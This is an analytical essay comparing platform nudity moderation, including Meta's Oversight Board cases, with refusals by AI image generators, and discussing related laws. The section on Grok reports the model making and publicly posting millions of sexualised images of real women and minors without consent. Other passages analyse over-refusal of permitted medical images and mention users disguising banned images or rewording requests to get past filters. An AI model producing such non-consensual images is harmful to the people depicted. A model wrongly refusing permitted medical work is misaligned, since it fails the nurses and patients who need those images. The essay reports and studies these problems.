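This is weak evidence of a sixfold loosening for teenagers. OpenAI warned in August that scores from different reports are generally not directly comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, tests and marking. The August report called the test "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on "Safe Completions for Users Under 18", so the company may have changed what it measures. In August it also found no statistically significant difference between the GPT-5.5 versions and the new models on the under-18 test, even though scores for sexual content ranged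 from 0.888 to 0.984, a wider gap than Luna's later fall.

The October version may not have lasted long either. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, three weeks after the first. A ChatGPT user may be talking to a different model from one month to the next, while Meta's public rule on nudity can go months without an edit.

### Telling drift from a deliberate change

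Users often notice a change before anyone measures it. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quoted a member of OpenAI's forum who thought the filters had "eased up a bit" after the company relaxed its Model Spec in February 2025, then tightened again. The user complained that this contradicted OpenAI's usage policy. In a later forum thread, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one person had asked ChatGPT about the promised December launch and was told that explicit content would never be allowed.

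These complaints are evidence of a gap between what people expected and what they got. They can't show its size, because people who got what they asked for had little reason to write. The "policy" they cite also wasn't always the written rule. The February spec still barred erotica outside suitable contexts, so a refusal to write an explicit scene for entertainment followed the rule. The person asking about December was relying on Altman's promise, and a chatbot isn't a reliable source on its maker's plans. The first user's claim that the filters eased and then tightened comes closer to describing drift, though one person's experience could also reflect chance or differently worded requests.

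A better method is to send the same requests before and after a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, did this when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some of its other protections had worsened.

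The comparison is good evidence of what changed for teenagers but weaker evidence of why. The teenage version is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings around ChatGPT, not a separate model. OpenAI had also introduced new default models on 6 August, which may have caused some of the differences. To separate the causes, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the new model with and without the teenage settings. When a developer keeps older models available to programmers, a tester can do part of this by sending the same request to both versions on the same day. Nobody outside Meta can do that with a classifier that Meta has replaced.

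Such a test also needs enough requests. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of permitted requests in one month and 10 per cent in the next. With 100 requests each time, the tester would expect to see 5 refusals and then 10. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.037

The difference of 0.05 is only about 1.3 times the standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 requests each time, the standard error drops to about 0.012, and the same difference is more than four times as large as that. A handful of refused or restored drawings is therefore too few to settle whether a model has become stricter. The requests should also cover both permitted and banned images, because otherwise a tester couldn't tell whether the model has become stricter or just better at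 distinguishing the two.

Numbers alone can't establish whether a company meant to make a change. When a change is deliberate, the company usually publishes a dated edit or an announcement, the change usually affects the category the company named, and the company usually defends it when people complain. Tumblr's ban fits this pattern, although its classifier also removed much that the ban didn't cover. Unintended changes tend to follow a new model or classifier and affect cases that nobody named, and the company tends to apologise or make repairs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant.

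Meta admitted the mistake and restored the post, which suggests it didn't intend to ban the breast examination video. Whether the removal was drift or a single error depends on what happened to similar posts. If other health videos from 2014 disappeared in the same week, a scan or a new classifier is the likely cause, and Meta could check its records for such removals. If a company quietly tightened a filter on purpose, that would be harder to detect, because it would look like drift to outsiders until someone reported the wrongful removals and the company decided not to fix them.

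## What appeals, audits and outside review have corrected

Facebook took about nine months to repair the filter that had removed the Brazilian breast cancer post. The filter deleted the post in October 2020, the Oversight Board ruled in January 2021, and the company changed Instagram's detection system in July 2021. This correction has the clearest public record of any from the Board's nudity cases.

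### Repairing the breast cancer filter

The Board concluded that the classifier failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in the picture. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* disputes this. It says the system already took account of text laid over images, but had been trained on too few breast cancer posts, which were rare compared with nudity that broke the rules. The company also couldn't train the system to ignore everything that mentioned breast cancer, because some people were adding those words to banned images to evade detection.

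Better text recognition would have been enough if the classifier had merely failed to read Portuguese. But if people use the words as a disguise, someone has to check whether the picture matches the words.

Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* explains that the company improved how Instagram uses text to identify a breast cancer context. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, this helped send to human review an additional 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. Pornography labelled "breast cancer" therefore goes to a human reviewer instead of being approved automatically. The change added only about 83 reviews a day.

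Meta didn't report how many of the 2,500 items its reviewers left up. If most were disguised pornography, the repair saved few health posts. Meta also chose a month far from October, when awareness campaigns would probably raise the number. Meta made the repair on Instagram, so it may not have protected the old breast self-examination video that Meta wrongly removed from Facebook.

### The Board's thirteen nudity recommendations

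The Oversight Board made nine recommendations in the breast cancer case, three in the 2023 case about the transgender and non-binary couple, and one in the 2025 case about indigenous women. The table compares the status Meta gave each one in June 2026, in its *Oversight Board recommendations*, with the public evidence. Some of that evidence comes from a tracker the Board published around spring 2023. "Complete" means that Meta has done as much as it agreed to do and will give no further updates, so a recommendation can be both partial and complete.

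| Year | What the Board asked for | Meta's status, June 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better detection of text on images | Fully; in progress | Repair made in July 2021, with one month's figures |
| 2021 | Tell users which specific rule they broke | In part; complete | Board found proof of partial implementation |
| 2021 | Tell users when automation acted | Fully; complete | Board found no published proof by 2023 |
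| 2021 | Human appeal against automated nudity removals | Fully; complete | Board listed it as declined in 2023 |
| 2021 | Regular audit of a sample of automated removals | No separate entry | Board found no published proof by 2023 |
| 2021 | Publish the number of automated removals and the share reversed | In part; in progress | Board noted progress in 2023 |
| 2021 | Say in Instagram's short guidelines that the nudity ban isn't absolute | In part; complete | Board noted progress in 2023 |
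| 2021 | Add breast cancer awareness to Instagram's long guidelines | In part; complete | Company published new wording |
| 2021 | Explain that the Community Standards take precedence | In part; complete | Board noted progress in 2023 |
| 2023 | Assess the nudity rule's effect on human rights, then adopt criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender | In part; complete | Rule still singles out female nipples |
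| 2023 | Explain what counts as an offer of sex or a suggestive pose | In part; complete | Board noted progress in 2023 |
| 2023 | Bring internal guidance on solicitation into line with the public rule | In part; complete | Guidance is unpublished |
| 2025 | Publish the exception for bare-chested indigenous women | Assessing feasibility; in progress | Missing from the November 2026 rule |

The two accounts conflict over human appeals. In 2021 Meta answered that reviewers already handled most appeals, and that anyone could appeal a nudity removal to a reviewer unless the pandemic had reduced capacity. It also said it typically introduced automated removal only when this was at least as accurate as its reviewers, although a system that is accurate overall can still misjudge rare images. In 2023 the Board listed the recommendation as declined, but Meta now lists it as fully implemented. Meta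 may have changed its practice since then, or it may be counting the appeals it already offered. The Brazilian user appealed when reviewers were scarce, so a guarantee of human review that lapses during shortages wouldn't have helped.

Human appeals have other weaknesses. In a 2021 case about hate speech, the Board asked Facebook to let people say in an appeal that their post fell under an exception, and to prioritize those appeals for human review. Meta partly adopted the first recommendation and was still assessing the second five years later. It was also still assessing whether to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, and it declined to explain publicly how it closes some appeals automatically.

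An audit could find mistakes that nobody appeals, so it may be the most useful of the thirteen measures. Meta merged this recommendation with the one on text detection. The Oversight Board classified it as something Meta reported doing, or said it already did, without publishing evidence. Meta's claim is plausible because it audits the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement. But without published results, outsiders can't tell how often Meta checks nudity removals or what it finds.

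Meta has closed the recommendation for a human rights assessment of the nudity rule, apparently without publishing an assessment. The status Meta gave the recommendation doesn't show which part of it the company carried out. The public still doesn't know whether a gender-neutral rule would expose more women to non-consensual intimate imagery, the question that divided the Board.

Meta can also mark a recommendation "complete" without meeting its main request. In a case about a church attack in Nigeria, the Board asked Meta to notify Instagram users when it put a warning screen on their posts. In its March 2026 update, Meta marked this as partly implemented and complete, but acknowledged that it doesn't explicitly notify these users. Meta has put mastectomy photographs behind a label since May 2025, so a woman who posts one may not learn that Meta has labeled hers.

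Success rates therefore depend on what counts as success. In January 2023, Gizmodo's *Meta’s Nudity Policies Discriminate Against Trans People, Oversight Board Says* reported that Meta had chosen to comply fully with about 40 of more than 130 recommendations, or roughly 30 per cent. That November, Meta's *Q3 2023 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2023) gave a figure of 77 per cent, which included recommendations Meta had only promised to explore. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counted "implementation or progress" on 74 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's figure is more credible than Meta's because the Board requires proof of implementation, but it also includes unfinished work.

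### What the 21 per cent restoration rate measures

Between April and June 2022, Meta reversed 21 per cent of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed. This figure is compatible with very different overall error rates, because it excludes removals that nobody appealed. Suppose Instagram removed 10,000 posts, users appealed 1,000 of the removals, and reviewers restored 210 posts. Assuming reviewers judged every appeal correctly, 2.1 per cent of all removals were mistakes if the unappealed ones were all correct, and 21 per cent were mistakes if the unappealed ones were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

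People may be more likely to appeal when they have a good case, which would make the overall error rate lower than 21 per cent. But some people with a good case don't appeal because they believe the removal notice. Instagram's notice to the Brazilian user omitted the health exception, although Meta acknowledged that the equivalent Facebook notice would have included it.

Appeal reviewers make mistakes too. For example, they wrongly upheld both removals of the couple's photographs. If reviewers restored 210 of 1,000 appealed posts, all of them permitted, but missed 30 per cent of the wrongful removals, then 300 of the 1,000 removals were wrong. The restoration rate also leaves out the permitted posts that Instagram never removed, so it doesn't measure how likely Instagram is to remove a mastectomy photograph.

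The 2022 figure is also a poor guide to current enforcement. Meta announced a higher confidence threshold for removals in January 2025, and in its March 2026 update it described a "company-wide shift away from automated detection" towards reports from users. This shift should reduce mistakes like the one in Brazil, but it could give more power to people who maliciously report mastectomy photographs.

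Grimm analysed a European Union database in which platforms record their moderation decisions, and found about 500 million decisions a month in the second half of 2025. They included more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million account closures a month, most of them by Meta. These totals cover every kind of rule and don't show how many decisions were wrong. In 2021 the Board had asked for more useful figures on how many automated removals were made under each rule and what share human reviewers reversed. Meta still listed that work as in progress in June 2026.

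### The cost of delay

The user made the Brazilian post for a campaign in October, so restoring it in December couldn't undo the harm, which the Oversight Board called irreversible. Even an urgent Board case can take most of a month, so only Meta's own appeals could work quickly enough for a month-long campaign. The July 2021 repair came before the next Pink October, so the case may have helped other people's campaigns more than the user's own.

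The indigenous women's case took longer. Meta referred the Brazilian party's picture of Yanomami women and the German newspaper's post to the Board between July and September 2023. The Board published its decision in June 2025, at least 20 months later. The two posts stayed up in the meantime, but other users had no public exception to rely on, and still had none more than three years after the referral.

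A company can also prepare for awareness campaigns it can predict. The Board asked Meta to explain how it prevents wrongful removals during periods such as Eating Disorders Awareness Week. Meta agreed in January 2026 to do so in full but had not finished by June. During Breast Cancer Awareness Month each October, it could send more of the doubtful posts to reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

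### What a refused user learns

In 2022, Grimm asked DALL·E 2 for a painting of a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon and received a warning. It gave no specific reason, only a link to a policy with eleven categories of banned content, so he couldn't tell whether the violence, the religious subject or something else had triggered it.

OpenAI's newer models can give a reason and offer an alternative when they decline a request, but a filter may still return only an error. Even a written explanation can be wrong, because the model may not have information about which safeguard blocked the image.

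Developers have some reason to be vague, since telling people exactly which word triggered a filter would help them get round it. Naming the rule would reveal much less, because the rule is already public. If a filter blocked the nurse's drawing of breast cancer symptoms, OpenAI could tell her that it had classified the drawing as erotica and that the rule allows medical images, so she would know the refusal was probably a mistake.

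OpenAI doesn't seem to offer a formal way to appeal a single refused image, beyond contacting its help centre. An appeal that took several days would do little for someone who needed the image that afternoon. But a button for reporting wrongful refusals could help later users if the company checked the reports and corrected its filters.

### Testing and public comment

OpenAI has published over-refusal figures for an earlier image generator, but they didn't count permitted nudity separately, and its regular scores for sexual content don't cover over-refusal. Outsiders therefore can't easily track refusals of permitted nudity from one model to the next.

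A developer could adapt the audit that the Board recommended to Facebook. It would need a sample of permitted requests, including those that the model accepted, because a sample of refusals alone can't show what share of permitted requests fails. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is about 10 per cent, the number of requests needed to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

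1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864

This is a small number for a company with more than a billion weekly users. Finding the right requests is harder, because people rarely ask for mastectomy or breastfeeding pictures. Reading them also raises privacy concerns, because people may describe their own bodies or illnesses. A developer could avoid this by writing its own test requests, but these might miss the wording that real patients and nurses use.

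Outsiders have also run such tests, on harmless requests that sound sexual and on ChatGPT for Teens, but they risk losing their accounts. Grimm concluded from Reddit posts that tens of warnings in as many minutes seemed to be enough for OpenAI to close a DALL·E 2 account. Someone testing the limits of a filter could easily trigger that many, so developers would need to exempt approved testers from such closures.

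Public comment is a weaker check. The Oversight Board considered 24 comments in the breast cancer case, 11 from the United States and Canada and only five from Latin America, although the post was Brazilian. OpenAI also invites feedback on its Model Spec, and users' support for a "grown-up mode" influenced the 2025 revision. Meta has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have made a similar promise to people who comment on its rules. Commenters can judge only the wording of a rule unless they have their own examples of how the model applies it.

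### Why refusals leave less evidence

When a platform removes a photograph, the owner usually still has a copy, and people who saw the post may notice that it is gone. Aftenposten could print Nick Ut's photograph on its front page and ask readers to judge whether Facebook should have deleted it. When an image generator refuses a request, the user has no picture to show. They can publish the request, but readers can't tell whether the image would have been medical or pornographic, and the same request may succeed the next day.

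Official records have the same gap. The European database covers what platforms do to posts and accounts, so a model's refusal to make a drawing has no obvious place in it. The developer may keep a record of the request and the refusal, but outsiders can't search it for patterns. They may therefore see few complaints even when a model has wrongly refused many people.

### Rewording the request or changing models

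For many ordinary requests, AI users arguably have less need of appeals, because they can reword the request or try another model. The nurse might get her drawing within a minute, while the Brazilian user waited until December. Changing image generators is also easier than leaving Instagram, where a campaigner would lose her audience.

The argument is weaker when the important detail is the one that triggers the refusal. A nurse can replace "naked woman" with "medical diagram", but she still has to mention the breast. Rewording a request can also change its meaning, as it did for about a third of the reworded requests in the OVERT test. Switching models may not help, since several systems in that test often refused harmless requests, and an employee using a hospital's app may have no other model to choose.

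Rewording a refused request also hides the mistake, because someone who gets the picture on the third attempt has little reason to complain, and the next person meets the same filter. Developers could find mistakes that no user reported by counting, in their own records, how often a similar request succeeds within minutes of a refusal. Some of those cases would be people getting round a correct refusal, so a reviewer would still have to check a sample.

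## Where the comparison between platforms and AI models fails

A sceptic could argue that platform nudity disputes predict little about AI models, because removing a picture is different from declining to make one. Instagram took down a picture that someone had made and published when it deleted the Brazilian breast cancer post, but no existing picture disappears when ChatGPT refuses to draw the same symptoms. This objection has a fairly good reply, as do some of the others, but the objection about real people's consent is much harder to answer.

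### Deleting a photograph and declining to draw one

The breastfeeding campaigners complained that Facebook had removed pictures of their own bodies. Someone whose request to an AI model is refused can't make that complaint. The developer can reply that it is deciding what its own program makes, as an illustrator may turn down a commission. Campaigns helped win some of Facebook's exceptions, so AI users, whose grievance is weaker, may win fewer.

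The difference is smaller when people use AI to edit pictures they already have. A mother might upload a photograph of herself nursing and ask for better lighting. If the AI tool refuses, the company has judged her picture unacceptable, much as Facebook did, although she keeps the original.

Users can also make refusals visible. One of the queer artists studied by Taylor and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for images of "intimacy" 24 times, and its moderation system refused five times. The artist laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the refusals. Few people would go to that trouble over a refused clinic leaflet, so campaigns against refusals will probably remain rarer than campaigns against removals were on Facebook.

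### Purposes that anyone can claim

An Instagram post usually comes with some evidence of its purpose, such as the caption, the replies and the account's earlier posts. In a request to an image generator, the only evidence may be a phrase such as "for a clinic leaflet", which anyone can type whether or not it is true. The caption on Instagram also stays with the picture, so other people can see and report pornography presented as health advice. When a user downloads a generated image, the stated purpose doesn't go with it.

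But captions can be false too, and Meta found people adding "breast cancer" to banned images to get past its filter. Platforms and developers both have to decide how far to trust a claim they can't check, and that should depend on how much harm a lie would do. If someone pretends to be a nurse to get a drawing of an invented woman's breast, the lie does little harm, so the ease of lying is a weak reason to refuse. It is a strong reason to refuse a nude image of a colleague to someone who claims to have the colleague's permission, because a lie would produce a fake nude of a real person without their consent.

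### Diagrams, questions and altered pictures

A platform mostly keeps, labels, restricts or removes a picture, while a model can substitute a diagram or a milder version. If the nurse's request is unclear, the model can also ask whether she wants a realistic picture or a line drawing, and the line drawing might suit her leaflet better. Instagram removed the Brazilian user's post without asking any questions first. Some mistakes should therefore do less damage in AI models than on platforms.

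This only helps if the system asks before it blocks. Even then, asking the user can't establish whether a real person has consented, because the system has only the user's word for it.

### An invented body and a real one

Meta bans sexual photographs by default because the people in them may not have consented. An image generator can avoid this problem by drawing someone who doesn't exist, so a developer that copied Meta's default would refuse many drawings that expose no real person.

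For images of real people, the comparison fails in the other direction. A platform that leaves up a stolen photograph spreads harm that someone else started, but a generator that makes a fake nude of a real woman creates the harmful image, and can do so for anyone who has a photograph of her. In the indigenous women case, the Oversight Board inferred consent partly from the way two women looked into the camera. Such signs of consent are worthless in generated images because a generator can fake them.

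Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board case of Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* summarises the Board's July 2024 decision on two such images. One was a nude resembling an Indian public figure, posted by an Instagram account that shared AI images of Indian women. Another user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, and then closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the picture only after the Board had selected the case. The other image, from a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a nude American public figure with someone groping her breast. Meta's system removed it automatically because its digital fingerprint matched one the company had already stored.

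The nudity policy covered only the American image, because it showed someone squeezing a breast. The Indian image didn't meet Meta's definition of a close-up of bare buttocks. Both images broke a separate rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in Meta's bullying and harassment policy. An Indian charity that helps victims get such pictures removed told the Board it hadn't known about that rule. Looking for body parts had led Meta to remove a permitted picture in the breast cancer case, and the same approach would have left up the Indian image, a fake nude of a real woman.

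The Board decided that Meta should remove both images. It had recommended labels for misleading videos in an earlier case, but a label wouldn't help here, since the woman suffers even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. The Board asked Meta to move the rule to its policy on sexual exploitation, to say "non-consensual" instead of "derogatory", and to treat the use of AI as a sign that the person hadn't agreed.

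The Board accepted that presuming a lack of consent would sometimes lead Meta to remove consensual pictures, and cited its own breast cancer and gender identity cases. It didn't want Meta to presume this about all intimate images, because the company's automated tools would then take down too much legitimate material. AI developers could similarly presume a lack of consent whenever a request would undress or sexualise an identifiable person, but not when the body is invented. This would disadvantage people who want such images of themselves, such as a patient who wants to see how breast reconstruction might look.

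Fame affected enforcement in this case, as it does with newsworthiness allowances. Meta stored the American picture's fingerprint partly because press reports suggested the picture was spreading, but it stored the Indian picture's fingerprint only after the Board asked about it. If a schoolteacher's neighbours share a fake nude of her, press reports are unlikely to alert Meta.

### Grok's "Spicy" mode and the images on X

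Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought X in 2025. That August, xAI released an image and video generator called Grok Imagine, with a setting named "Spicy". Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, asked the generator for pictures of Taylor Swift at a music festival and used the setting to turn one into a video. The video showed Swift taking off her clothes, although Weatherbed hadn't asked for nudity.

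xAI had few people to prevent such results. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

In late December, users of X began asking Grok to alter photos other people had posted, often to put women in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

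Several groups measured the sexualised images that Grok produced on X. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* used two AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images, and people checked a selection of the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, and Computer Weekly reported one by the research group AI Forensics.

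| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 3.0 million sexualised images of men, women or children, out of 4.6 million images |

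CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised. With a sample of that size, chance adds a margin of error of only

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points. The definition matters much more, because CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed minors. That figure corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the analysis judged every age correctly.

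None of these totals measures how many images were non-consensual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented. In a smaller study reported by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Even if only a tenth of the New York Times' 1.8 million images were non-consensual, Grok would have posted 180,000 such images in nine days.

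Many of these pictures would have complied with a ban on visible nipples, since a bikini covers them. They were harmful because someone had altered a real person's photograph without her consent. X's written rule already required adult content to be consensual, so xAI's model was making images that the company's own platform prohibited.

A sceptic can fairly say that the disputes over breastfeeding photographs gave no warning of the Grok scandal. Those disputes were mostly about platforms removing too many images, whereas Grok produced images it should have refused to make, much faster than victims could report them. But the scandal isn't evidence against permissive rules for invented bodies. A developer can let its system draw an invented body for the nurse and still have it refuse to undress someone in a photograph, provided that the system can reliably tell the two requests apart.

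On 8 and 9 January, X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, so fewer people could make such images, but this did nothing about consent. X added technical blocks some days later. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal, which didn't help women in countries without such a law. Blocking new images also didn't remove the old ones, and CCDH found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of minors were still on X.

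Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It had issued no notice of contravention when it answered a freedom of information request soon afterwards (Ofcom, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, 2026). In October it was still publishing updates on the investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) found that Grok had kept running in the United States with little government intervention.

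The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. X changed Grok within about two weeks of the outcry, while the regulators' investigations lasted most of the year. The outcry depended on Grok posting its images in public, where victims and journalists could find them, and a private app could have made the same images and attracted far less attention.

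### What the law forbids

American law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The deadline protects victims but leaves little time to check for false complaints, so platforms may also remove some consensual images. Gao and colleagues report that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed after the Act passed because it had lost a critical service provider. OnlyFans was similarly dependent on its banks.

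British law also covers the person who makes or orders the image. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a specific crime since January 2024. Creating one of an adult, or asking someone else to, has been a crime since February 2026. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, platforms must take proportionate measures to stop users from encountering such images. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the images from spreading.

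The Online Safety Act, which imposes these duties on platforms, doesn't cover every AI service. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A small developer could therefore avoid the Act by blocking its chatbot from generating pornography, and the cheapest way to do that might be a crude filter that also blocks medical nudity.

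The European Union went further and banned certain AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added the ban to the EU's AI Act, and it applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

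A company that supplies an AI system breaks the EU ban on "nudify" apps and non-consensual sexual deepfakes if it intends the system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

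The ban doesn't cover most of the uses that platform exceptions protect. The nurse's drawing is lawful because it shows no identifiable person. Non-realistic artistic nudes are also lawful, as are medical simulations the patient has consented to. Doctors may also use such simulations to diagnose or treat someone who can't consent, for example in an emergency. Editing an existing nude is lawful if the edit doesn't expose more of the body, so the mother's request for better lighting in her nursing photograph is lawful.

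Meta's exception for art depends on the medium, while the EU's test is whether the image is realistic and the person identifiable. Under the EU's rule, an artist may generate a cartoon nude of a politician but needs consent for a lifelike one. Meta seems to have tried a realism test for digital images and later abandoned it. Like Meta, the EU treats female and male breasts differently. Its explanation of the ban lists "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae" among the intimate parts and doesn't mention male ones.

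The ban does not apply to realistic images that leave the intimate parts covered, unless they show sexually explicit activity. It would therefore probably have allowed many of Grok's bikini pictures, though other laws might apply. But companies may refuse more than the ban requires. Under these provisions, a company can be fined heavily for weak safeguards but not for refusing a lawful medical drawing.

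In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the European digital rights group EDRi criticised legislators for rushing the ban and using the wrong process. It also objected that companies could still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed new provisions more than it needed to enforce existing ones. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites still accessible on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, though that is too soon to judge it.

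### Sexual images of minors and doubts about age

Neither Meta nor OpenAI makes any exception for sexual images of minors. The exceptions for adults depend on the person's consent or on a purpose that justifies showing the body. A child can't consent to a sexual image, and medical pictures of a child's body don't need to be sexual.

Such an image is also unacceptable when the child is invented. Realistic fakes can make it harder for investigators to find real victims, and EU legislators warned that synthetic material risks normalising abuse. The EU ban allows only defences that already exist in national law. These cover work such as criminal investigations and tests of whether an AI system will produce the material, but not a user's artistic reasons.

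An absolute ban on sexual images of minors also affects images of adults, because a filter has to judge age by appearance. Let p be the chance that the person shown is a minor, C the harm of allowing an image of a minor, and B the harm of refusing an image of an adult. Refusing does less expected harm when pC is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B / (B + C)

If C is 999 times B, the company should refuse whenever p is above 0.1 per cent, so it would refuse to make a picture of an adult over even a slight doubt.

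Such a low threshold can block images of many young adults. Suppose a filter estimates ages from photographs with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. To let through only one in a thousand 17-year-olds, it would have to refuse everyone it estimated to be under about 26, because 17 + 3.09 × 3 ≈ 26.3. It would then refuse 98 per cent of 20-year-olds and 11 per cent of 30-year-olds. These numbers are invented. No published test seems to have measured how often doubts about age block permitted images of adults.

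An invented person has no true age to check, but the generator can change how old that person looks. The nurse's leaflet works just as well if the woman in it is plainly 50. An older-looking figure is less useful to an artist who wants to draw a nude 20-year-old, or to a surgeon who needs to show a young patient what her scar may look like.

Doubts about age affect the research as well. AI Forensics found that about 2 per cent of the people in Grok's images appeared to be 18 or younger. It used an AI model to assess their ages, and the category included 18-year-olds, who are adults.

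### Which mechanisms carry over

Some mechanisms arise whenever a company tries to separate permitted nudity from banned nudity, and these are the most likely to carry over to AI models. Mechanisms that depend on someone having posted a picture, or on the public being able to see the decision, are weaker in AI models. The table sorts the mechanisms for images of invented people.

| Mechanism on platforms | In AI models | Reason |
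|---|---|---|
| Filters detect bodies and miss the purpose | Survives | Developers also filter requests and finished images |
| Enforcement changes while the rule stays the same | Survives | A new model or filter can change what the system refuses |
| Companies retreat when sexual content threatens more valuable business | Survives | Large fines add to the pressure |
| Long lists of exceptions cause mistakes | Weakens | A model can judge context without a long list, though age and identity add new questions |
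| Campaigns win new exceptions | Weakens | Refusals are private, and users have lost no picture of their own |
| Only well-connected users get allowances | Weakens | Any user's request can get a judgement in context, though some permissions depend on the account |
| Appeals and outside review correct mistakes | Weakens | Users can rarely appeal a refusal, and no outside body reviews it |
| Repeated review removes permitted posts | Reverses | The user can try again after a refusal |

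For sexual images of real people, the main danger is that a company allows too much. Repeated attempts are especially dangerous because someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague needs the filter to fail only once. The closest platform precedent is the 2024 case of the Indian public figure, in which a victim's picture stayed up because nobody read the report. The disputes over breastfeeding and mastectomy photographs offer little guidance because the people in those pictures usually wanted others to see them.
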